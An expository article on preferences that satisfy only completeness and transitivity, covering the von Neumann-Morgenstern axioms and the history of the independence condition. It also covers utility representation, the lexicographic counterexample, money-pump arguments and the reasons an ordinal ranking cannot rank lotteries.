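# Preferences that satisfy only the first von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, and why they combine badly with probabilities

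## The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and the place of the first

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes depend on chance. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and recommends the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn 1988) gives the example of an even bet to win $21,000 or lose $20,000. The bet is worth $500 on average, but a sensible person may still turn it down, because losing $20,000 can hurt more than winning $21,000 helps.

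Bernoulli took the averaging for granted, but the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern tried to derive it. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they set out conditions (axioms) on preferences between risky prospects and claimed that any agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility. They published the proof in the second edition, in 1947.

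The first von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom seems the mildest. It requires that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences do not form a cycle. Critics of the theory usually attack one of the other axioms. What is an agent like if it has only a consistent ranking, and how well does that ranking combine with probabilities?

### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is a final result, described in all the detail the agent cares about. If someone minds whether her $100 came from a gift or a theft, "having $100" does not fully describe an outcome. A lottery is a finite list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. A sure outcome is a lottery with only one outcome.

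A mixture of two lotteries, written pX + (1-p)Z, gives the agent lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise, never both. In an example from an online textbook chapter, *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, X pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Z pays 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a fair coin decides between them. The chance of ending up with 2 is then half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6, which is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.25 for a payment of 0, 0.15 for 1 and 0.2 for 3.

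The theory treats the coin toss followed by the lottery as the same thing as a single lottery with those four probabilities. Economists call this rule the reduction of compound lotteries. It is easy to overlook because modern presentations build it into the definition of a lottery. Two prospects with the same final probabilities are then one object, so the agent cannot prefer either to the other. The theory cannot describe someone who prefers two draws to one because they enjoy suspense, unless the suspense is included in the description of the outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern listed the rule as an axiom and remarked that, of all their axioms, it came closest to excluding a taste for gambling for its own sake.

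### The conditions and the theorem

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or finds them equally good. Someone with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo can prefer Lisbon, prefer Oslo or find them equally good, but completeness rules out finding the two impossible to compare.

Transitivity means that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Completeness and transitivity together make the agent's preferences a weak order, which is a ranking from top to bottom with ties allowed.

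Independence requires that the agent prefer X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1-p)Z to pY + (1-p)Z, for every Z and every p above 0 and at most 1. If it prefers tea to coffee, it must also prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, with water otherwise in both cases. The usual defence, as Fishburn reports it, treats the mixture as having two stages. With probability 1-p the agent gets Z whichever mixture it took, so the choice makes no difference. With probability p it gets X or Y, so its preference between the mixtures should match its preference between X and Y.

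Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For an agent that prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to nothing, some chance of getting $100 is exactly as good as getting $40 for sure. The axiom excludes lexicographic preferences, which rank options by a first criterion and use a second only to break ties. Fishburn describes it as "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than part of anyone's intuitive idea of rationality, though he grants that it has some common sense to it.

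Now the theorem. An agent's preferences over lotteries meet all these conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that

the agent prefers X to Y exactly when Σ X(x)u(x) > Σ Y(x)u(x),

where X(x) is the probability that lottery X gives to outcome x, and the sums run over all outcomes. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. A second function u′ represents the same preferences exactly when u′ = au + b, for some number b and some a above 0. Utility therefore works like temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree but agree on whether one gap is twice another.

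That is much more than ordinal utility, which records only the order of the options, so any order-preserving relabelling works equally well. The labels 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 rank three outcomes the same way, but as utilities in the theorem they describe two agents with quite different attitudes to risk.

The gaps between utilities need not measure strength of feeling, though many economists read them that way in the first decade after 1944. Fishburn separates the two ideas by asking which sum lies midway between $0 and $100. On Bernoulli's approach, it is the sum x for which the step from $0 to x matters to the person as much as the step from x to $100. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum that the person finds as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The two sums can differ, and the theorem uses only the second.

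### Building a utility function for three outcomes

Let A be $100, B be $40 and C be nothing. Completeness and transitivity put these outcomes in order, with A at the top and C at the bottom. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 because the unit and zero point of the utility scale are free choices.

Next, we ask the agent what chance of getting A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Continuity guarantees that there is an answer. Independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that a larger chance of A is always better than a smaller one. If the answer is 0.6, we set u(B) = 0.6.

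Then take any lottery, say L, with probabilities 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. It is an even mixture of B and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. Because B is as good as a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of C, replacing B with that lottery gives a mixture as good as L, by independence. (Independence as stated concerns strict preference, but if the agent prefers neither of two lotteries, it can prefer neither of the matching mixtures, and completeness then makes them equally good.) The reduction rule turns the new mixture into a simple lottery over A and C that gives A with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is also the expected utility of L.

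A rival lottery M gives A with probability 0.42, B with 0.1 and C with 0.48. The same swap makes M as good as a 0.48 chance of A. A 0.50 chance of A and a 0.48 chance of A both contain 0.48 of A and 0.50 of C. They differ only in the last 0.02, which goes to A in the first and to C in the second. The agent prefers A to C, so by independence it prefers the 0.50 chance. Since L is as good as the 0.50 chance and M is as good as the 0.48 chance, transitivity implies that the agent prefers L to M, although M pays $46 on average and L only $40.

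The procedure is the same with more outcomes, with one question for each intermediate outcome. If there are infinitely many outcomes and none is best or worst, Fishburn fixes two lotteries, one better than the other, and builds a scale between them. He then does the same for wider and wider intervals and shows that all the scales agree where they overlap.

In this construction, the first axiom serves mainly to set up the order and to chain the comparisons together at the end. Continuity provides the 0.6, and independence justifies multiplying it by a probability.

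### How many axioms there are, and the one that was missing

The 1944 book arranges its axioms in three groups. Group 3:A, the "complete ordering", requires that exactly one of "equal", "better" and "worse" holds between any two items, and that "better" is transitive. Group 3:B connects the ordering with mixing, and group 3:C contains the algebra of mixing, including the reduction rule. Later writers rearranged the list. N. E. Jensen's 1967 version, which Fishburn uses, has three axioms: order, independence and continuity. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025), which writes the theorem for the proof-checking program Lean 4, also has three axioms, with completeness and transitivity together as the first. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* has four because it lists completeness and transitivity separately.

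What "the first axiom" means depends on how the axioms are grouped. In the list of four, it is completeness alone, which an agent could satisfy while preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. In the 1944 grouping and in Jensen's, it is completeness and transitivity together, which is what "the first axiom" means from here on.

The 1944 list of axioms does not include independence. This puzzled readers for years, since expected utility implies it. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the puzzle to the fact that von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms for "utilities" rather than lotteries. The theory makes sense if a utility here is a class of equally good lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then mixed these classes with probabilities as if each class were a single lottery.

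To mix two classes of equally good lotteries, one picks a member of each and mixes those. This only makes sense if the class of the resulting lottery doesn't depend on which members one picks. Suppose X and X′ are equally good. Then pX + (1-p)Z and pX′ + (1-p)Z must also be equally good, which is independence for equally good lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker compare this condition with mass. Physicists may add the masses of two joined objects only because replacing one object with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. That fact about mass is well tested, but the corresponding condition on preferences is an assumption, and experiments have often found people violating it.

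Norman Dalkey saw the point in a 1949 paper that few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, without explaining why the 1944 list lacked it. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) conclude from letters and personal recollections that Nash probably found it on his own, while Marschak had worked it out in conversation with colleagues. They judge that von Neumann and Morgenstern should have stated it. Edmond Malinvaud gave the first published explanation of the omission in 1952.

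In the meantime, the gap had caused mistakes. Group 3:B contains weaker versions of independence, such as the condition that an agent who prefers V to U also prefers any mixture of the two to U alone. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that such conditions were enough for expected utility, but Paul Samuelson persuaded Savage in 1950 that they were not.

Striking groups 3:B and 3:C from the 1944 system therefore leaves more than a ranking, because part of independence remains as long as the objects are classes that one can mix. To isolate the first axiom, one has to state it for the lotteries themselves.

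Another way to redraw the line between the first axiom and the rest is to derive the ordering instead of assuming it. Fishburn does this with a set of axioms equivalent to Jensen's: continuity, independence for even mixtures of equally good lotteries, and a condition he calls convexity. Under convexity, an agent that prefers X to Y, and finds X at least as good as Z, also prefers X to any proper mixture of Y and Z, with matching clauses for "worse" and "equally good". Completeness holds automatically because he counts any absence of preference as indifference. Transitivity follows from the axioms. Suppose X is as good as Y, and Y as good as Z, yet the agent prefers X to Z. Let M be the even mixture of Y and Z. By convexity, M is as good as Z and worse than X, so the even mixture of X and Z is better than M. But X and Y are equally good, so by independence those two mixtures are equally good,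 which is a contradiction. Strong enough conditions on mixtures can thus produce a ranking, although a ranking by itself implies nothing about mixtures.

### The other form of continuity

Continuity as stated above has an exact form: some mixture of A and C is precisely as good as B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Jensen, used a different form. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some mixture is worse, where both mixtures give A a probability strictly between 0 and 1. (Without that restriction the requirement would be empty, since A and C themselves would do.)

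Given the first axiom and independence, the two forms are equivalent. As the chance of A rises from 0 to 1, the mixture gets steadily better, so there is a threshold at which it stops being worse than B. If the mixture at the threshold were better than B, then by the better-and-worse form, one could mix in a little more of C and still have something better than B. But this would lower the chance of A below the threshold, where no mixture is better than B. A similar argument shows that the threshold mixture cannot be worse than B, so it is exactly as good. In the other direction, if a 0.6 chance of A is exactly as good as B, then a 0.61 chance is better and a 0.59 chance is worse.

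Without independence, the two forms of continuity are no longer equivalent. An agent might rank A for certain highest, C for certain lowest, and all other lotteries, including B, as tied in between. The exact form then holds, because any proper mixture of A and C is tied with B. The better-and-worse form fails, because no proper mixture is better than B. So for preferences that satisfy the first axiom and little else, it matters which form of continuity someone means.

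I. N. Herstein and John Milnor made a related change in 1953. They required independence only for even mixtures of equally good lotteries, but assumed a stronger continuity axiom. Under that axiom, if each mixture in a series is at least as good as B and the mixtures' probabilities approach a limit, the mixture at that limit is also at least as good as B.

### Two ways of having only the first axiom

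"Only the first axiom holds" can describe two quite different agents.

One kind of agent ranks sure outcomes but has no preferences between lotteries. Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote decades before von Neumann and Morgenstern, thought utility was only an ordering of riskless futures. Independence and continuity are neither true nor false of such an agent, because they constrain preferences about mixtures, and it has none. Its ranking doesn't determine a choice between a certain $40 and a chance of $100.

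The other agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries but meets no further condition, so its preferences may be bizarre. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* takes it as obvious that a person would prefer a 90% chance of $10 to a 40% chance, but the first axiom does not guarantee this. An agent could rank a certain $10 first, a certainty of nothing last, and everything in between by how close the chance of winning is to 40%. This ranking of all lotteries over the two outcomes is complete and transitive, but it places the 40% chance above the 90% chance.

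This second agent is still coherent in a single choice, meaning that its choices from every set of options follow one ranking, without cycles. Coherence over a sequence of choices is a different property, which requires that the agent still prefer its earlier plans when the time comes to carry them out. The usual test for a failure of coherence is the money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, in which an agent that follows its preferences pays for something it could have kept for free.

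## What completeness and transitivity secure when nothing is uncertain

When every option is a sure outcome, satisfying the first axiom is enough for an agent to rank any finite set of options in tiers, with equally good options sharing a tier.

Complete and transitive preferences can rank three options in 13 ways. Six put the options in a strict order, three put one option above a tied pair, three put a tied pair above one option, and one ties all three. Completeness alone allows 27 patterns, because in each of the three pairs the agent can prefer the first option, prefer the second, or find them equally good. Transitivity excludes the other 14. Two of these are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In six more, the agent prefers A to B and B to C but finds A and C equally good, or the same pattern holds with the letters swapped. In the remaining six, the agent prefers one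 option to another but finds the third exactly as good as each of them.

### Choosing from menus

An agent with such a ranking can choose from any menu, meaning any set of available options, by taking something from the highest tier on it. If it instead picks the best option from each half of the menu and then the better of those two, it gets the same result as if it had looked at the whole menu at once.

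Someone who sees only an agent's choices can test whether they follow a ranking by using the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 for consumers' purchases. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, states it for menus of any kind. Under the axiom, an agent that takes x when y is available never takes y and rejects x when both are available. If options tie, the agent counts as taking every option it would be willing to take.

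Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that if an agent chooses something from every finite menu, its choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when they follow a complete and transitive ranking. It is easy to show that choices that follow such a ranking satisfy the axiom. If the agent takes x when y is available, then x ranks at least as high as y, so the agent cannot accept y and reject x from another menu that contains both.

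For the other direction, x counts as at least as good as y if the agent is willing to take x when offered only x and y. The agent takes something from every pair, so this comparison is complete. Now suppose that x is at least as good as y, that y is at least as good as z, and that the agent is offered all three. If it is willing to take z, then by the weak axiom it is also willing to take y, and if it is willing to take y, it is also willing to take x. It takes one of the three, so it must be willing to take x. By the weak axiom, it is then also willing to take x when offered only x and z, so x is at least as good as z. A similar argument shows that its choices from larger menus follow the same ranking.

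The menus of three are essential. In one of Border's examples, an agent takes x over y, y over z, and z over x, but never faces all three together. These choices satisfy the weak axiom. If the agent had to choose from all three, any choice would break the axiom. For instance, if it took x, it would be choosing x with z available, although it had earlier rejected x for z.

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) separates two conditions that the weak axiom combines. Choices from pairs have to form a ranking, and choices from larger menus have to follow it. In one example, a shopper ranks fruit consistently in pairs, with apples first, bananas and kiwis tied, and dates last. Offered all four, the shopper would take either apples or dates, which doesn't follow the ranking. In another, a traveller prefers Amsterdam to Brussels and finds Korea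 exactly as good as either. Offered all three, the traveller would take Amsterdam or Korea. That choice fits the pairwise comparisons, but the comparisons aren't transitive, so they don't form a ranking.

Some apparent failures come from describing the options in too little detail. In Schenone's retelling of a story by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken over steak tartare but switches to steak tartare on learning that the restaurant also serves frog legs. The diner takes the frog legs as a sign of a good restaurant, and is willing to eat raw beef in one. If steak tartare from a good restaurant is a different outcome from steak tartare from a doubtful one, the diner hasn't reversed any preference.

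Completeness and transitivity don't limit what an agent can want. Border describes someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. They take $1,001 when the only alternative is $1, and $2 when all three sums are available. Most people would find these choices irrational, but they follow a single ranking.

### Writing the ranking as numbers

For a finite set of options, numbering the tiers from the bottom up gives an ordinal utility. This doesn't always work for an infinite set, which may have no lowest tier, or may have a further tier between any two. Fishburn's *Ordinal measurement* gives a construction that works whenever the tiers are countable, meaning that they can be listed as first, second, third and so on, not necessarily in order of preference. The tier in place j on the list gets a weight of 1/2^j, and an option's utility is the sum of the weights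 of all the tiers below it.

Suppose the list is silver, gold, bronze, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the agent prefers gold to silver and silver to bronze. Each tier's utility is the sum of the weights of the tiers ranked below it, so gold gets 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, silver gets 1/8 and bronze gets 0. If tin is added fourth on the list and ranks below bronze, the other three utilities each rise by 1/16 and their order stays the same. The weights never add up to more than 1, so the sums exist even when there are infinitely many tiers. If the agent prefers x to y, the sum for x includes everything in the sum for y, plus the weight of y's own tier, so x gets the higher number.

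When there are too many tiers to list, the first axiom no longer guarantees a utility function. One exists exactly when the options include a countable order-dense subset, which is a countable set D such that, whenever the agent prefers x to y, some member of D lies between them or ties with one of them. Varma notes in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (1989) that the modern proof uses a theorem by Georg Cantor on ordered sets.

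Given such a set, a small change to the earlier construction produces the utility function. We list the members of D and give the jth a weight of 1/2^j. The utility of x is the sum of the weights of the members no better than x, with those worse than x counted twice. If the agent prefers x to y, the member of D that separates them counts at least once more for x than for y, so x has the higher utility. Conversely, if a utility function exists, so does such a set, because the function places the options on the number line, where countably many points are enough to separate any collection of points.

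In the 1950s, Gérard Debreu gave economists a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the options are bundles of goods that form a connected region, and sufficiently small changes to two bundles never overturn a strict preference between them. Then a complete and transitive ranking of the bundles has a continuous utility function. The von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity axiom is a different condition because it concerns probabilities rather than quantities of goods.

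Textbooks sometimes leave out the extra condition. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises Eugene Fama and Merton Miller for claiming that completeness and transitivity alone are sufficient for a utility function to exist, and points out that this can be false even when there is only one good.

### A coherent ranking with no utility function

The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order on the plane. Each option is a pair of real numbers (x, y). The agent prefers the option with the larger x or, if the x values are equal, the one with the larger y. A collector might rank diamonds this way, by weight first and by clarity only among stones of exactly equal weight.

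Suppose that this ranking had a utility function u. For each weight x, the collector prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is a fraction between the two numbers. Pick one and call it q(x). Now take any smaller weight x′. The collector prefers (x, 0) to (x′, 1), because weight comes first, so

u(x, 1) > q(x) > u(x, 0) > u(x′, 1) > q(x′) > u(x′, 0).

Different weights therefore have different fractions. One can list all the fractions, but Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers. For any list, one can construct a missing number by making it differ from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on. There are too few fractions for each weight to have its own, so u cannot exist.

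For the same reason, the ranking has no countable order-dense subset. Any option that lies between (x, 1) and (x, 0), or ties with one of them, has weight x, so the set D would need a separate member for every weight.

The collector's choices are still coherent, because the ranking is complete and transitive, the collector can pick the best stone from any finite menu, and the weak axiom holds. No ordinary utility function represents the preferences because the number line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals. Two numbers for each stone, compared in order, do represent them. If the collector's instruments measure weight and clarity only to a fixed number of decimal places, the options are countable and an ordinary utility function exists. With weight x and clarity y both on a whole-number scale from 0 to 9, one such function is 10x + y.

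A shopper whose preferences can't be represented by a utility function can still buy the same things as someone whose preferences can. Border points out that a shopper with lexicographic preferences over two goods spends everything on the first good, as would someone whose utility was the amount of that good. But in an example based on Marcel Richter's work, no utility function generates the shopper's purchases at all prices. This shopper cares first about the total quantity of two goods and breaks ties by the amount of the second, and so buys only the cheaper good, or only the second if the prices are equal.

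### The case against cycles

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with someone taking up a university post in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. Holding A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and is willing to make the same trades again.

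The money pump works on an agent who considers one offer at a time, but it can fail against one with foresight. In the standard version that Gustafsson analyses, the agent starts with A and is offered C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. A− is A minus a payment small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B.

If the agent knows about all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards. At the third offer, it would take A− over B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A−, while refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C to A, and so presumably to A−, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer would then leave it with C, and refusing would leave it with A. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with C, which it prefers to A, without paying anything.

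Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem by asking for the payment first. The agent again holds A and knows the whole scheme:

1. It can accept A−, which means paying a small sum to keep A and ending the scheme.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, which also ends the scheme.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C or keep A.

At the third offer, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, accepting gives it B and refusing leads to C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept. At the first offer, accepting gives it A− and refusing leads to B. It prefers A− to B, so it pays. But it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

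Backward reasoning often assumes that an agent would still trust itself to act rationally after acting irrationally, which is hard to defend. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption, because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the scheme. Suppose the agent could reach all three offers without making a mistake. It would take C at the third, so refusing B at the second would be a mistake, a contradiction. Suppose instead that it could reach only the first two without a mistake. It would take B at the second, so refusing A− at the first would be a mistake, again a contradiction. Rationality therefore requires the agent to pay at once.

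Gustafsson extends the scheme to cycles of any length. If the agent's preferences also stay the same when amounts change by a penny, a longer series of offers can make it pay more than $1,000,000. Paying is a sensible response to the first offer, given what the agent would do later, so he concludes that the fault lies in the cyclic preferences.

The argument also assumes that an agent who prefers one option to another would pay at least some small amount to get it, and that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Finally, it assumes that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which they would force such a payment. Gustafsson uses this last premise to answer the objection that nobody ever meets such an exploiter. He doesn't claim that people with cyclic preferences are likely to lose money.

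The most contentious premise is that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. An agent that resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and did so, would keep A for free. But at the third offer, it would have to turn down C, which it prefers to A, to stick to its earlier plan. Someone who thinks this can be rational has a reason to reject the argument.

The agent might also try to escape by redescribing the outcomes. Perhaps it prefers A− to B, but prefers B to "A− when I could have kept A". Gustafsson replies that if agents could draw such distinctions without limit, no series of choices would count as irrational. He counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them.

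Some cycles disappear under a reasonable redescription of the outcomes. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly when the only alternative is the mountains. Staying at home when it is cowardly is a different outcome from staying at home when it isn't, so the preferences don't form a cycle.

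### Ties and gaps

The Upfront Money Pump works only against cycles of strict preference, which account for two of the 14 intransitive patterns for three options. The other 12 contain ties, and some look harmless. Border says he may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in his coffee, for every n, but is certainly not indifferent between one microgram and ten million.

Such preferences can still be orderly. *Ordinal measurement* covers a class of them in which each option has an interval of numbers, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's whole interval lies above the second's. If one, two and three lumps of sugar have the intervals 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, the agent has no preference between neighbouring amounts, because their intervals touch, but it prefers three lumps to one.

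Gustafsson extends the money pump to ties by first turning them into strict preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but finds C and A equally good. If the payment is small enough, the agent still prefers A− (A minus the payment) to B. If any small cost is enough to break a tie, it also prefers C to A−. Its preferences over A−, B and C then form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. But the premise that any small cost breaks a tie is a special case of transitivity, as Gustafsson admits. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the trip to Boston cost $1.

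His other argument avoids that premise by using three gambles that depend on the same three events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose the agent prefers A to B, finds B at least as good as C, and finds C at least as good as A. Gamble 1 is at least as good as gamble 2 in every event, and better in event 1. Likewise, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. If the agent always prefers one gamble to another when it is at least as good in every event and better in an event with positive probability, the agent has a strict cycle again.

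So this defence of transitivity for sure outcomes relies on a principle about gambles that the first axiom does not provide. Both arguments about ties also assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Completeness is more controversial. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does without it. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and doubted that rationality requires it, in a passage quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023). Adding a small bonus to one of two options can show whether someone finds them impossible to compare or just equally good. If someone can't rank an apple against an orange, adding a penny to the apple may not help, whereas it would normally break a tie. Even without completeness, *Expected Utility Theory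 without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok 2001) shows that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms. The agent counts one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

Gustafsson replies that completeness doesn't require a stored ranking of every pair, only a way of reaching one when needed, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. He also gives a money pump against an agent that holds A and cannot rank it against B, even after small costs to either. The agent gets four offers in turn and can accept only one: pay a small sum to keep A, pay a larger sum to keep A, swap A for B, or swap A for a slightly worse version of B. It might accept or refuse the last offer, so it should accept the third, because refusing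 risks the worse version of B and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B. At the second offer it might pay the larger sum or go on to take B, so it should pay the smaller sum at the first, for the same reason. This argument needs two extra premises: that a gap in preferences survives small costs to either option, and that an agent should avoid risking a worse result when it cannot gain anything it prefers. Gustafsson derives the second from other principles, including that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's preferences or beliefs are already irrational. But an agent that always settles such cases by a fixed rule may know that it would never take the worse option, which seems to make the precaution unnecessary. His answer again depends on the premise that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, so the argument for completeness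 is less secure than the one against cycles.

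## Why a ranking of outcomes does not rank lotteries

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C. If its utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and B has 0.9, so the agent should take B. If its utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0, the coin toss still has 0.5 but B has only 0.1, so the agent should take the coin toss. Both sets of numbers are equally correct as ordinal utilities, since both put A above B and B above C, so the ranking alone does not determine which option the agent should take.

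An increasing relabelling preserves the order of the numbers but not the gaps between them, and averages depend on the gaps. Squaring 0, 6 and 10, for example, gives 0, 36 and 100. The order is the same, but 6 is above the average of 0 and 10, while 36 is below the average of 0 and 100.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows only positive linear rescalings of a utility function, because any other change would alter how the function ranks some lotteries. Suppose one function places B 60% of the way up from C to A, and another places it 70% of the way up. A lottery with a 65% chance of A, and C otherwise, is better than B by the first function but worse by the second. Whenever two functions put B at different heights, they disagree about any lottery between A and C whose chance of A falls between those heights.

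Utility functions that rank sums of money in the same order can give the same gamble very different values. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. (The game has no limit on the number of tosses, so it isn't a lottery in the strict sense used here.) If utility is simply the number of dollars, the game's value is its average payoff, which is infinite. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that the utility of a sum is its square root, which makes the game worth a little under $6. With Bernoulli's logarithm of total wealth, it is worth exactly $4 to someone who owns nothing else.

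### The ordinalist challenge

By the early twentieth century, many economists, including Francis Edgeworth and Irving Fisher, shared Pareto's view that utility is only an ordering. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that, on this ordinalist view, someone who chooses tea over coffee reveals that tea has more utility for them, but no such choice could reveal that it has twice as much. If utility isn't a numerical quantity, it makes no sense to tell people to maximise its average.

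Ordinalism drew on the positivist idea that untestable claims are meaningless, which few philosophers now accept. But *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that the ordinalists still had a point. If someone's utility for tea is 5, the number should describe some fact about the person, just as 19 centimetres and 7.48 inches describe the same physical fact about a pencil.

The zero and unit of the scale are free choices, so we can set tea at 1 and coffee at 0. We then need a reason to put milk at -1 rather than -7, since milk ranks last either way.

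One response was to measure strength of preference directly. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ragnar Frisch, Oskar Lange and Franz Alt each gave axioms for comparisons such as "I prefer A to B more strongly than I prefer C to D". Enough comparisons of this kind fix the utilities apart from the zero and the unit. But they don't establish that a choice between lotteries should follow the average strength of preference.

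The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a different answer in 1926 by looking at choices under uncertainty. His method starts with a proposition p that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake and considers exactly as likely as not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the test for the second condition. If the agent prefers X to Y, but is indifferent between getting X if p is true and Y otherwise, and getting Y if p is true and X otherwise, then its degree of belief in p is one half. Bets on p can then be used to place other outcomes on a utility scale. If the agent finds B for certain exactly as good as a bet that gives A if p is true and C otherwise, B's utility is halfway between those of A and C.

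Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version is simpler because it uses lotteries with known probabilities. The earlier three-outcome construction placed $40 between nothing and $100, but the method also works for outcomes outside the range of the two that fix the scale. Let getting nothing have utility 0 and getting $40 have utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between $40 and a 60% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, then $100 must have utility 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If it is indifferent between getting nothing for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of $40 and a 20% chance of losing $30, then the loss must have utility -4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-4) = 0.

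This method can look circular, because it uses expected utility to find the utilities that expected utility was supposed to average. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that all measurement of hidden quantities relies on assumptions about how they affect things we can observe, and that this method can fail. An agent might find no lottery between A and C exactly as good as B, or might answer questions about different lotteries in ways that no single set of utilities fits. The method works only for agents whose preferences satisfy the other axioms as well as the first.

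The ordinalists were therefore right about rankings of outcomes alone. Ramsey and von Neumann got their numbers from a larger set of preferences, which included preferences between risky options. The economist William Baumol called the result "the cardinal utility which is ordinal" (quoted by Fishburn), because the agent is only asked which option it prefers.

### What the order does settle

Some pairs of lotteries need no information about gaps. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example with two gambles on one fair coin:

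| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $4 | $2 |
| Gamble 2 | $1 | $3 |

Gamble 2 pays more on tails, but gamble 1 is at least as likely to reach any given sum, and for some sums it is more likely. Gamble 1 has a 50% chance of paying at least $4, while gamble 2 has none. Gamble 1 is certain to pay at least $2, while gamble 2 has only a 50% chance of doing so. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $3, and both are certain to pay at least $1.

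This relation is called stochastic dominance. Lottery X dominates lottery Y if, for every outcome, X is at least as likely as Y to give something at least that good, and for some outcome X is more likely to do so. Francis and Gustafsson treat preferring the dominant lottery as a requirement of rationality, and cite *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (Quirk and Saposnik, 1962) for the principle. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, versions of the idea go back to 1932, but economists and statisticians have used it widely only since about 1970.

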